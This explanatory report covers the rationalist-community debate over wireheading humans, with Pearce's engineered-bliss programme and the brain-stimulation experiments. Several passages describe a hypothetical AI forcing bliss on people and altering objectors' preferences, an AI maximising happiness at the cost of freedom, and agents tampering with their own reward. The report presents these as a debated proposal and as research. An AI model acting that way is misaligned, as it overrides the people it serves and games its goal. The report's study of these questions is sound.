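# The rationalist-community debate over wireheading humans, 2007 to 2012

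## What was the debate about, and who took part?

Between 2007 and 2012, the writers and readers of two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, debated whether a very powerful artificial intelligence should, if it could, give everyone the greatest pleasure a mind can feel for as long as the universe lasts. The direct way would be to act on the brain's reward system, which the community called "wireheading". Most participants did not want it. A minority could not see what was wrong with it and said that the others had never explained. In *Why No Wireheading?*, muflax (2011) asked, "Can someone give a reason why wireheading would be bad?" after collecting every argument against it that a search turned up and ranking them from weak to very weak.

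People who favoured wireheading did so for different reasons, and a reply to one argument often did not address another. In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Muehlhauser (2011) argued against the view that all human action aims at pleasure. A commenter on the post set out the reasoning he was attacking: people want only pleasure for its own sake, an AI should maximise whatever people want for its own sake, and so it should maximise pleasure. The commenter agreed that this argument fails, but asked who was actually making it and whether defenders of pleasure had a better one. Someone can also hold that pleasure is the only good thing while granting that people want other things, and evidence about human desires does not by itself refute that view.

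### Two meanings of "wireheading"

In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent current into their brains. Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) depicted human addicts using the same kind of device and called them wireheads. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, traces the term to the rat experiments and doesn't mention Niven.

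Researchers also apply the word to machines. A reinforcement-learning system learns by trying to collect a numerical reward, and it might find a way to raise that number without doing the task. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compared the rat's lever with the "delusion box" in a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. The box lets a software agent increase the reward it observes. Hibbard considered the analogy exact only for agents that have a reward signal to tamper with.

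An AI that wireheads itself is cheating on its goal, whereas one that wireheads humans may be doing exactly what its builders asked, if they told it to make people happy and wireheading was the most effective way to do so. This report covers only the human case, so "wireheading" refers to that from here on.

Participants pictured wireheading in different ways. Some imagined an electrode and a battery. muflax meant the strict version, in which a procedure finds all of a brain's reward circuitry and stimulates it, like "a vastly improved heroin". He counted excitement and every other enjoyable feeling as reward, along with bliss. Several of Muehlhauser's readers preferred to imagine a perfect simulated world with themselves in charge of it. One of them argued that a state without variety could never produce the promised maximal pleasure, so only the simulated world could. A commenter under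 muflax's post was willing to enter such a simulation, provided they could reach real people from inside.

Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, pointed to another ambiguity in the word "wireheading". A surgeon with the right tools could make someone enjoy the stimulation and crave more, enjoy it and not care whether it stopped, or enjoy every minute and still want it to end. A person who accepts or refuses wireheading could have any of these in mind.

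### Why the question looked practical

Overcoming Bias began in late 2006 as a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Its main writers were the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. LessWrong grew out of it in 2009 as a community site where any member could post and readers voted on posts. Many people on the two sites expected that machines would eventually far exceed human intelligence, and that such a machine would reshape the world to fit whatever goal it had, so someone would have to choose that goal.

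"Make people happy" would be a dangerous goal to give a strong optimiser, though it was the obvious candidate, being short and kind and seeming to cover most of what people ask for. People who pursue happiness usually end up protecting freedom as well, because free people tend to be happier. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a later reference site, explains why this does not carry over to an AI designed to maximise happiness with no separate goal of freedom. Such a system would protect freedom only until it found a better way to raise happiness, and the outcome it would rank highest is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

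Philosophers had long used imaginary pleasure machines, especially Robert Nozick's "experience machine" of 1974, to test what people value. Writers in the rationalist community treated them as something an AI might really be designed to provide, and they thought an error in either direction would be enormous. If pleasure is all that matters, an AI that leaves people in ordinary, intermittently happy lives wastes nearly everything it could have achieved. If other things matter too, an AI that maximises pleasure destroys them.

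### The vocabulary

The community called a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humans a friendly AI, or FAI. Much of the wireheading argument was about what "good for humans" means, which this definition leaves open. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

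Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does not rule out wireheading in advance. A commenter under muflax's post used CEV to restate the question as whether people would choose wireheading if they knew more and thought faster. Wei Dai, another regular on the site, had already suggested that a friendly AI might tell people that they would prefer to be wireheaded if they knew what it felt like.

The end point of pleasure maximisation was called orgasmium, or hedonium, meaning matter arranged to have as much pleasure as possible and to do nothing else. It need not be a person. An AI that cared only about the total amount of pleasure would have no reason to keep a human body, memory or personality unless these helped produce more of it. The related word "utilitronium" appears in the title of Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), which presents the views of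 the philosopher David Pearce.

Two moral theories recur in almost every thread. Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Preference utilitarianism holds that the right act best satisfies what people want, "whatever that may be" (Tomasik, 2013, *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*). In daily life the two theories usually agree. Kaufman (2012), in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, gives the example of someone who prefers chocolate to candy because the chocolate will be more enjoyable, so satisfying the preference also produces more pleasure. The theories conflict when someone believes that wireheading would feel wonderful but still doesn't want it.

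Preference utilitarians must also specify whether later preferences count. Kaufman said he meant people's current preferences. If later ones count too, someone who forces wireheading on an unwilling person can defend it by citing how badly that person afterwards wants it to continue.

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The post that opened the debate, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (Yudkowsky, 2007), used a headache to show how easily people value one thing in both ways. A blogger with a headache takes ibuprofen and goes on writing. He values the relief for its own sake, but it also lets him finish the post, and nothing in the act shows that relief was his only aim. Yudkowsky argued that happiness can result from nearly everything people do without being the sole reason for any of it. To reduce all value to happiness,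 one would have to show that nothing else ever counts. His own unfinished list of terminal values included art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship. The broader thesis that human values cannot be reduced to one or a few simple rules became known on LessWrong as complexity of value.

### Two meanings of "utility"

Much of the confusion in these threads came from the word "utility". In decision theory, utility is a number that represents choices. If an agent prefers A to B, its utility function u gives A the higher number, u(A) > u(B). If the agent's choices between gambles are also consistent in certain ways, one can pick the numbers so that the agent always takes the gamble with the highest expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. This definition doesn't involve feelings, so it also applies to an imaginary machine that wants only paperclips.

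These utility numbers have no natural zero or unit. If a function u describes someone's choices, then a·u + b describes the same choices for any positive number a and any number b. Commenters under Sotala's post concluded that an outcome can have more or less utility than another outcome, but not positive or negative utility in itself. They also concluded that comparing one person's utility with another's requires a further assumption about how the two scales line up.

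Wireheading may change what a person wants, so one commenter suggested judging it by the person's utility functions from before and after the change and accepting the more pessimistic result. Another asked what happens if someone multiplies all the numbers in one of the functions by 0.01. This is a problem for the proposal because the multiplication leaves the preferences unchanged but can change which result is more pessimistic.

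Suppose a person gives ordinary life 8 and wireheading 2 beforehand, and gives ordinary life 3 and wireheading 9 afterwards. The pessimistic scores are 3 for ordinary life and 2 for wireheading, so ordinary life wins. Multiplying the later numbers by 0.01 doesn't change the person's preferences at either time, but the pessimistic scores become 0.03 for ordinary life and 0.09 for wireheading, so wireheading wins.

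Hedonistic utilitarians use the same word, "utility", for an amount of pleasure, or of pleasure minus suffering. That quantity does have a zero, where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the theory requires that different people's amounts can be added together. LessWrong writers sometimes kept the two meanings apart by calling units of the decision theorist's quantity "utilons" and units of pleasure "hedons".

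Participants often failed to distinguish between two meanings of "utility". Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, said in a 2010 post that whatever a person chooses has the higher utility by definition, and then that good utilitarians try to maximise utility, as though both statements were about the same quantity. When a reader objected, he accepted the criticism. Conflating the two meanings makes wireheading look like something rational agents must want. A commenter on muflax's post called wireheading a result of utility maximisation, assuming that utility ultimately measures bodily sensation. Without that assumption the conclusion does not follow, because an agent can consistently maximise utility and care nothing for its own sensations.

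### The participants

Yudkowsky set the terms of the debate, beginning with a 2007 post that grew out of a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. They had discussed pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and Yudkowsky said he would never take them. Over the winter of 2008 and 2009 he wrote a series of posts, including *High Challenge* in December 2008, on what he called fun theory, an account of what would make a very long future worth living.

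Alexander, who later wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, drew on neuroscience in *Are wireheads happy?* to ask whether people and animals with electrodes in their reward systems enjoy the current or only want more of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog and became head of the Singularity Institute later in 2011, used the same research to argue that people desire things besides pleasure. LessWrong's index page *Wanting vs Liking*, edited by Vladimir_Nesov, Byrnes and Muehlhauser, lists two posts by Alexander and two by Muehlhauser from 2010 and 2011.

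The boldest argument for wireheading came from a member called denisbider. *Welcome to Heaven*, posted in January 2010, argued that a friendly AI should use all available resources to create as many beings as possible and keep them in permanent enjoyment, altering the preferences of anyone who objected. The post received 27 points and 246 comments. Kaj Sotala replied the next day, disputing an argument from the comments that people who refuse wireheading may be mistaken about what they want.

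muflax stood nearer to denisbider, though more puzzled than militant, and compared talk of "valuing" things with talk of feeling the presence of the Holy Ghost.

Others are harder to place. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had designed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, accepted that human values are complex. But in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) he argued that complex values could produce a simple future, because perhaps a galaxy's resources would fully satisfy all but a few of them. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, compared hedonistic and preference utilitarianism and found that neither matched all his intuitions, though the hedonistic view came closer.

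Pearce had been writing on the subject since the 1990s, mostly outside the two blogs. His programme, hedonic abolitionism, aims to end all suffering through biotechnology. In *Wirehead Hedonism* he forecasts that this will be technically feasible within a few centuries. Instead of wireheading, he proposed "gradients" of lifelong well-being, in which people would feel better at some times than others but never bad. His ideas reached LessWrong partly through his site Wireheading.com, which Alexander drew on.

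| Date | Author | Post | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2007 | Yudkowsky | *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* | People have many terminal values, and they do not all reduce to happiness. |
| 19 December 2008 | Yudkowsky | *High Challenge* | A good future needs real challenges as well as pleasant feelings. |
| 2010 | Alexander (Yvain) | *Are wireheads happy?* | Wireheads may want the current without enjoying it. |
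| 25 January 2010 | denisbider | *Welcome to Heaven* | A friendly AI should put as many beings as possible into permanent bliss. |
| 26 January 2010 | Sotala | *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* | Wanting bliss after the procedure does not show that the earlier refusal was an error. |
| 30 January 2010 | Wei Dai | *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* | Complex values could still lead to a simple future, even one full of orgasmium. |
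| 11 June 2011 | Muehlhauser (lukeprog) | *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* | Neuroscience shows that people desire more than pleasure. |
| 18 June 2011 | muflax | *Why No Wireheading?* | None of the usual objections to wireheading is convincing. |
| 29 June 2012 | Kaufman | *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* | Forced bliss seems repellent, but preferences alone make a poor guide too. |

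## Why did some transhumanists welcome engineered bliss?

The case for engineered bliss predates the two blogs that argued over it. David Pearce set it out in 1995 and founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher Nick Bostrom three years later, according to *David Pearce*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to improve on human biology. They usually hoped for longer lives, greater intelligence and material wealth, but Pearce thought none of these would make people much happier without changes to the biology of mood.

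### Why Pearce thought suffering could end

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), Pearce argued that natural selection favored anxiety, sadness and discontent because they drove animals to do things that spread their genes, however miserable the animals were. He wrote in *Wirehead Hedonism* that cheerful, unworried creatures on the African savannah typically got eaten or outbred. On this account, that a feeling evolved is no reason to think it is good for the person who has it.

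Better surroundings would not solve the problem, because people adapt to them. After good luck or a loss, mood tends to drift back towards a personal baseline, which psychologists call a hedonic set point. They call the drift the hedonic treadmill. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* compares Pearce's view with the experience of the utilitarian John Stuart Mill. During a depression in his early twenties, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he worked for succeeded, and realised that he would not.

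Pearce proposed changing the brain itself. His early evidence came from the 1950s, when doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients the drug iproniazid. After a few weeks many of them became exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed before. According to Pearce, unlike users of recreational drugs, they did not need rising doses to stay that way. *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), based on talks he gave that year, compares electrodes, better drugs and genetic engineering. Pearce preferred genetic engineering because it could give a child a cheerful temperament from birth, without lifelong medication.

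The moral part of the argument appeals to what severe pain is like. Someone who has just caught a hand in a door doesn't want to hear about art and friendship, however valuable these are. Pearce added that, according to physics, no person or moment is special, and concluded that a stranger's agony deserves the same urgency as one's own. Physics cannot establish that conclusion, because physical facts alone don't determine what deserves urgency. He also needs a principle of impartiality, which many people already accept without any appeal to physics.

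Pearce's later thought experiment in *High-Tech Jainism* (2014) does not depend on that premise. He imagined humans meeting a civilisation with no disease, ageing or unpleasant experience, and asked how the humans could persuade its members to bring these back. If nobody would reintroduce suffering once it had gone, some of people's attachment to it is probably habit. This is a strong argument for ending suffering but a much weaker one for maximising pleasure, because a person can refuse to reintroduce migraines without thinking that every pleasant afternoon should be ecstatic. Pearce said in 2007 that maximising happiness is less morally urgent than abolishing suffering.

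### Gradients of well-being

Pearce complained that two stereotypes had distorted the idea of a happy future. One was soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which keeps a manipulated population content in a loveless society where intellectual progress has stopped. The other was the rat with an electrode in its brain, pressing a lever until it dies of self-neglect. In both, happiness means losing all interest in the rest of life. Pearce replied that drugs which raise dopamine tend to make animals explore more and find more things worth doing. This concerns motivation and doesn't show that the animals enjoy themselves more.

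Pearce wanted a mind that still has better and worse moods, all of them pleasant. *High-Tech Jainism* includes a rough scale, from −10 for a disposition to chronic severe depression, through 0 for neutral, to +10 for lifelong bliss. He believed that most people today cluster fairly close to 0.

Suppose a woman's mood is 0 on an ordinary afternoon, +3 when she finishes a long project, −3 after a quarrel with a friend and −6 when she touches a hot pan. Genetic engineers then find a way to raise all her moods by 7 points.

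| Event | Mood today | Raised by 7 points | Uniform bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a long project | +3 | +10 | +10 |
| An ordinary afternoon | 0 | +7 | +10 |
| A quarrel with a friend | −3 | +4 | +10 |
| Touching a hot pan | −6 | +1 | +10 |

After the change she never feels bad, but a quarrel still feels 3 points worse than an ordinary afternoon, so she has a reason to make up with her friend. Pearce claims that intelligent behaviour depends on sensitivity to differences, not on the absolute level of mood. Uniform bliss removes every difference, so the woman in the last column gets no warning from the pan, does not mind the quarrel and has no emotional reason to finish the project.

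In decision theory, adding a constant to a person's utility function doesn't change their choices, and Pearce relies on something similar here. But pleasure has a real zero, so the shift matters a great deal to a hedonist and would also change some choices. Today the woman might prefer being unconscious, which rates 0, to being awake for an hour of dentistry, which rates −4. After the shift, the hour awake would rate +3, and she would rather stay awake.

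It is unclear whether a brain could work this way. Any mood now above +3 would exceed the top of the scale, so her best days would all feel alike unless engineers also raised the ceiling, which Pearce expected them to do. A fall from +7 to +1 also might not make anyone snatch a hand off a pan, because pain may protect people partly by being unbearable. Pearce accepted that people who feel no pain are in mortal danger. He proposed first choosing embryos with gene variants for high pain tolerance, and only later relying on artificial devices to prevent injury.

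The proposal has the advantage of letting people keep their present values. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could keep that preference while enjoying music more, and the same goes for friendships and projects. Pearce would have liked to change many human preferences, particularly those for status and dominance, but he treated that as optional. He also asked people informally what set point they would choose for a future child. The average answer was +7 or +8, and more people than he expected chose +10. He called this evidence anecdotal. The wish for a cheerful child could also reflect ordinary parental ambition.

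Some people who rejected wireheading did not object to a higher set point for happiness. One commenter on muflax's post found pure orgasmium repellent and contrasted it with a change in brain chemistry that would make them very happy by default while keeping their emotional range and reactions to events the same. This is close to Pearce's proposal, and it avoids most of what people disliked about the electrode.

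### Three proposals under one name

People arguing about "bliss" often failed to distinguish three proposals: raising people's mood while still letting it vary, giving existing people permanent and uniform pleasure, and converting matter into orgasmium. Pearce promoted the first proposal.

Wireheading, as muflax used the term, meant uniform pleasure for existing people. Pearce did not condemn it. In 1995 he described it as a legitimate choice, among very many, for people centuries from now. In 2007 he advised against it because wireheads would not want to raise children, so natural selection would work against them, and because constant stimulation would leave them unable to respond to their surroundings.

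Both of these are practical objections, and a friendly AI would remove them. Wireheads in the care of a superintelligent machine would not need to notice danger, and the machine could decide whether there would be a next generation. Pearce conceded that people might one day hand everything unpleasant or dull to computers and robots while they enjoyed "uniform orgasmic bliss". He advised only that it would be more prudent to keep intelligence as well as happiness until people understood the consequences. For readers of LessWrong, who expected such machines, little remained of his case against uniform pleasure. denisbider's *Welcome to Heaven* also had the AI create new blissful beings.

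Orgasmium, also called hedonium, is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, without any people. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure because they spend most of their energy on things such as digestion and movement. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, the word "hedonium" comes from a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman on whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. Shulman also coined "dolorium" for matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible.

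Pearce thought classical utilitarians were committed to spreading bliss through the universe, whether they liked it or not. He described a "utilitronium shockwave" in an essay excerpted by Qualia Computing and dated 2013 in the contents list of *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017). Self-copying probes would spread through the galaxy and beyond at close to the speed of light, converting whatever they reached into blissful matter. A utilitarian who counts future pleasure equally with present pleasure would have a duty to work towards this even if it lay far in the future.

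He was sympathetic to the idea. He suggested that people recoil from utilitronium because they expect to lose themselves in it, yet seldom complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they forget who they are during it. The comparison shows at most that people welcome a short loss of self when they have a life to return to.

Pearce did not hold the theory that leads to the shockwave. In an interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), he said he is a negative utilitarian, someone who believes that only preventing suffering ultimately matters and that happiness is at most a tiebreaker. On that view, nobody has a duty to convert the galaxy once suffering has ended. A well-known problem with negative utilitarianism is that destroying all life would also end suffering. Pearce acknowledged this, but said that he does not advocate destruction and that genetic reform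 is the way to end suffering.

He also suggested a compromise with the classical utilitarians: the shockwave would spare the inhabited region and convert everything outside it. He guessed that most objectors would not mind if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium. The compromise protects existing people and gives up almost none of the total pleasure. It is less appealing to someone who hopes that descendants will one day do something more varied with the other galaxies.

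The hedonistic utilitarians had their own forum on utilitarianism, Felicifia, which Seth Baum founded around the end of 2006. The EA Forum's entry on Felicifia lists Shulman, the philosopher Toby Ord and Brian Tomasik among its contributors, and its members discussed wild animal welfare and the best timing for charitable gifts years before these became standard topics in effective altruism. LessWrong users also discussed the forum. A LessWrong post titled *Felicifia* introduced the site, and a comment on the post mentioned a Felicifia thread about whether the Singularity Institute was the best charity to support.

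Felicifia's members disagreed about orgasmium. One proposed pursuing utilitarian goals in order: abolish suffering, then maximise happiness while keeping everyone fully functional, then satisfy whatever preferences remain. This member said the proposal excluded wireheading. Another said they would prefer enjoyment without craving, which is closer to the permanent contentment that Pearce advised against. Open campaigning for orgasmium is easier to find in a later EA Forum post, *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, which called it the ultimate goal that utilitarianism implies.

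### Wireheading that avoids tolerance

Pearce largely left electrodes out of his proposals. Andrés Gómez Emilsson, a researcher who knows Pearce and shares many of his aims, tried to give the term "wireheading" a more favorable meaning. In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), he used "wirehead" for anyone who alters their own reward system to stay permanently happy, and asked how people could do this without ruining themselves.

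He took three categories of euphoria from an earlier study of the effects of psychoactive drugs. Fast euphoria comes with stimulants, exercise or the expectation that something great is about to happen. Slow euphoria comes with opioids, massage or a hug. Spiritual euphoria concerns a person's picture of life as a whole, and people look for it in philosophy, meditation and psychedelics.

Taking a drug repeatedly is the obvious way to fail at sustaining bliss. Each dose does less than the last, and coming down produces the opposite feeling, so stimulants lead to a long low mood and sedatives to constant anxiety. Gómez Emilsson believed that electrodes avoid both effects, but noted that mice and some humans who can stimulate themselves by pressing a button will do so and neglect food and sleep.

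He thought that a drug or device that caused no tolerance would still be dangerous if it delivered only one kind of euphoria. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing, which is why methamphetamine users can repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. It also narrows their concern to the present. A woman who can normally imagine herself in 2059 and save for retirement thinks about the next few hours when she is on the drug. The opposite danger is that, in a competitive economy, some people might stop caring how they feel in order to get more work done, and they might outcompete everyone else.

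Gómez Emilsson's solution was to link the three euphorias in a cycle, from fast to spiritual to slow and back to fast. Each would temporarily weaken itself and make the next one easier to reach. His two fictional wireheads, Leona and Link, wake up full of energy and work hard, spend the afternoon in strange creative states and relax deeply at night. They never feel bad and never want to stay in one state for long. He listed seven traits for such people, including moods always above neutral, a good enough understanding of their physical and social surroundings, and the ability to get out of any mental loop.

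The cycle is a clever answer to the problem of getting stuck, since tolerance, which usually makes pleasure fade, instead moves a person on to the next euphoria. But it does less than Pearce's gradients to keep people in touch with the world. In Pearce's scheme, mood falls because something has gone wrong, whereas Leona's mood changes because she has had enough of one euphoria, so she learns nothing from the change about her friends or her work. The list of traits includes an understanding of her surroundings, but the cycle does not provide it. No one knew how to build the cycle in a brain, either. Gómez Emilsson expected the work to cost billions of dollars and imagined centuries of experiments with drugs, implants and genes.

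### The evidence on set points

Pearce's programme depends on set points being real, largely biological and movable. The 1996 twin study he cites, by David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, supports the first two claims. It attributed about half of the variation in well-being between people to genetic differences, and nearly 80% of the variation that stays stable over years.

Pearce overstated how firmly the set point holds. In 2007 he said that six months after an accident that paralyses them, people are typically no less happy than before. But the 1978 study usually cited for such claims, by Philip Brickman and colleagues, found that paralysed accident victims rated their present happiness lower than a comparison group did. Richard Lucas later used long-running household surveys to show that people who became severely disabled remained less satisfied with life for years. Circumstances can do lasting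 damage, so better circumstances may also do more lasting good than Pearce allowed.

Gómez Emilsson described a statistical model by Zita Oravecz, Francis Tuerlinckx and Joachim Vandekerckhove that gives the idea of a set point a more exact form. Each person has a home base, a speed of return and a typical amount of random variation. Simplified to one dimension, it looks like this:

next mood = present mood + k × (home base − present mood) + random push

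If the home base is 0, k is 0.5 and no further random pushes occur, a person who falls to −4 after a setback recovers to −2 and then to −1. Pearce's proposal amounts to changing only the home base. With a home base of +7, the same setback takes the person to +3, and they recover to +5 and then to +6. In the model, then, a higher baseline is logically compatible with a normal response to events. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate control for each, and people who already live at a high baseline are better evidence on that point.

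Psychiatrists use the term "hyperthymic" for people who are very happy nearly all the time without being manic. Pearce describes them as energetic, productive and responsive to what happens around them. If he is right, unusual happiness need not make people passive. But hyperthymic people are within the present human range of happiness, and twin studies measure differences within that range, so neither is evidence for his forecast of well-being "orders of magnitude richer" than today's best experiences.

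The genes have also been harder to find than he hoped. *High-Tech Jainism* mentions "the depression gene" and "the pessimism gene" as material for parents to select. Psychiatric researchers have since failed to confirm many links between single genes and temperament. They now think that very many variants each have a small effect, so parents could not select for happiness by choosing one version of a single gene.

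### A woman with little pain or anxiety

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is the closest thing to a living example of Pearce's future. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) traced her condition to her DNA. The FAAH gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a molecule made by the body that acts on the same system as cannabis. Cameron has a less active version of FAAH and is missing a short stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) found that disrupting FAAH-OUT leads to chemical marks on the control region of FAAH that reduce the gene's activity.

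Anandamide may be only part of the explanation. Medical Xpress (2023) also reported changes in BDNF, a gene that earlier research had linked to mood, and ACKR3, a gene that helps regulate the body's own opioids.

Cameron feels almost no pain, heals quickly and is never anxious or afraid, according to MLO's *Study reveals unique molecular machinery of woman who can't feel pain*. She has lived an otherwise ordinary life, which is encouraging for Pearce. But she can't rely on pain to warn her of injury, as in the hot pan example above. William Haseltine's *No Pain, FAAH-OUT* recounts that she broke an arm while roller-skating as a child and didn't know until her mother saw it hanging strangely.

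Pearce told Joy in 2025 that scientists should study people like Cameron to find the hidden drawbacks of being "innately but not uniformly happy". Her case supports moods that vary at a high level and has little to do with uniform bliss. But she is only one person, and the absence of fear and pain differs from great pleasure. A Twitter user who searched the UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' genetic and health data, found several people with the same mutations and no unusual resistance to pain. The check was informal, but it raises the possibility that something else about Cameron also matters.

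Joshua Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative in 2023, in conversation with Pearce, to develop a treatment that would reproduce the effects of Cameron's mutations in adults and in farm animals. The organisation abandoned the plan, and its *An Update* (May 2026) gives the Biobank search and a Pfizer trial as two of the reasons. In the trial, a drug that blocked the FAAH enzyme raised anandamide about tenfold in patients with osteoarthritis but gave no useful pain relief. The organisation also pointed out that Cameron's brain had developed with her unusual chemistry from before birth, so the same chemistry might do little for an adult. It had found no reliable way to deliver the genes.

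The Pfizer trial is good evidence against a quick way to reproduce Cameron's resistance to pain. It is weaker evidence about mood, since the patients had painful joints and took the drug as adults. The objection about development also doesn't rule out embryo selection, which Pearce had always preferred. That route has stalled for other reasons. Pearce blamed the scandal over He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who produced the first gene-edited babies. He told Joy that routine gene therapy to raise mood is "decades away at best" and that suffering will probably last several more centuries.

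Work on pain is moving faster than work on happiness. In January 2026 Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy 'switch' may offer non-addictive pain relief* reported a preclinical gene therapy that acts on pain centres in the brain and is meant to avoid opioids' risk of addiction. The Far Out Initiative now wants to use focused ultrasound on a few brain circuits that it associates with chronic anxiety, defeat and the unpleasantness of pain. It aims to reduce persistent distress while preserving the response to real danger, much as Pearce's gradients preserve the difference between a good day and a bad one. In May 2026 it was seeking $100,000 to keep going for a year while it looked for larger funds and research partners.

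## Does stimulating the brain's reward system feel good?

Rats will press a lever to receive electrical current in certain parts of the brain, which shows that they will work for it but not that they enjoy it. Since the late 1980s, neuroscientists have measured effort and enjoyment separately and found that the two do not always match. Most people on both sides of the wireheading debate assumed that current in the right part of the brain feels wonderful, a belief that began with the rat experiments.

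### Rats that pressed for current

James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where he had sent a pulse of current into its brain. He and Peter Milner, at McGill University, then built a box in which a rat could switch on the current itself by pressing a lever. Four of the rats in their 1954 paper had electrodes in the septal area, a region near the midline, deep in the front of the brain. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, these rats spent 75–92% of the time responding when the lever delivered current, and 6–21% when it did not.

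Olds (1958) described the method in more detail in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, so the rat had to let go and press again to get more. With no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and about five times an hour or fewer after that. When the current stimulated a rewarding site, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more. It was about 5,000 an hour in the back part of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and up to 7,000 in one part of the midbrain.

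Olds also checked that the rats were seeking the current rather than just stuck in a repetitive movement. Hungry rats learned a maze for current almost as quickly as others learned it for food. The rats running for current took over 100 seconds on their first run on day one and 12 seconds on their first run on day four, even though they had not yet received any current that day. In another test, well-fed rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. They endured more pain to reach the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to reach a meal.

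The familiar story of a rat that presses a lever for brain stimulation until it dies is only partly right. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in its hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed. Rats with electrodes in the septal area behaved differently. One pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the whole day, as though it had had enough. In a later experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats had a short period each day to choose between food and current, and some starved.

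### Heath's patients

In 1950 Robert Heath, of Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes deep in the brains of psychiatric patients and of people with epilepsy or severe pain. *The Orgasmic Brain* (Hooper and Teresi, 1986) describes a device that some patients wore on their belts. It had three or four buttons, each connected to a different part of the brain, and it counted the presses. The Orgasmic Brain also describes a film of a withdrawn woman who began to smile and giggle when a technician in another room stimulated her septal region. She told Heath that he must be hitting "some goody place".

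Heath's best-known patient, recorded as B-19, was a chronically suicidal 24-year-old man with epilepsy. Heath used the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual, and B-19 agreed to this while in police custody. Hooper and Teresi report that one patient, evidently B-19, stimulated his septal region about 1,500 times an hour. Heath's paper, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, gives 1,500 as the total for a session of about three hours, or roughly 500 an hour. B-19 protested each time the staff took the device away.

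Craving could explain B-19's protests, but he also described enjoying the current. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) list pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence among the states he reported and they observed.

Other patients had mixed feelings. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) concluded from two cases that people will press a stimulation button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The physiologist José Delgado retold one of these cases in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969). A man with narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep without warning, had a stimulator for 17 weeks and most often pressed the button that stimulated his septal region. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and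 anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. He may have been pressing for the good feeling, for the orgasm or to stay awake, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of presses.

In *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2011), Muehlhauser told LessWrong readers that a careful reading of the transcripts shows that, with a few exceptions, electrodes caused wanting, not liking. But Delgado's book, which Muehlhauser cites, includes many reports of pleasure. It summarises what happened when doctors stimulated 643 electrode contacts in 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease.

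| Reaction to the current | Number of contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 |
| Clearly good mood with slight euphoria | 31 |
| Euphoria beyond normal limits, and a wish for more | 8 |
| Enjoyment, then complete satisfaction for a while ("orgasm") | 3 |
| Sometimes pleasant and sometimes unpleasant | 38 |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or other unpleasant reactions | about 200 |

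Records of what patients said and how they looked are better evidence about pleasure than counts of how often a subject pressed for stimulation. Mild comfort was common, but euphoria beyond normal limits occurred at only about 1% of the electrode contacts. In one of Delgado's cases, doctors stimulated a point on the left temporal lobe of an 11-year-old boy 16 times during an interview. Eight times, he responded that he felt good or something similar. He said nothing of the kind during the 22 minutes when they stimulated other points.

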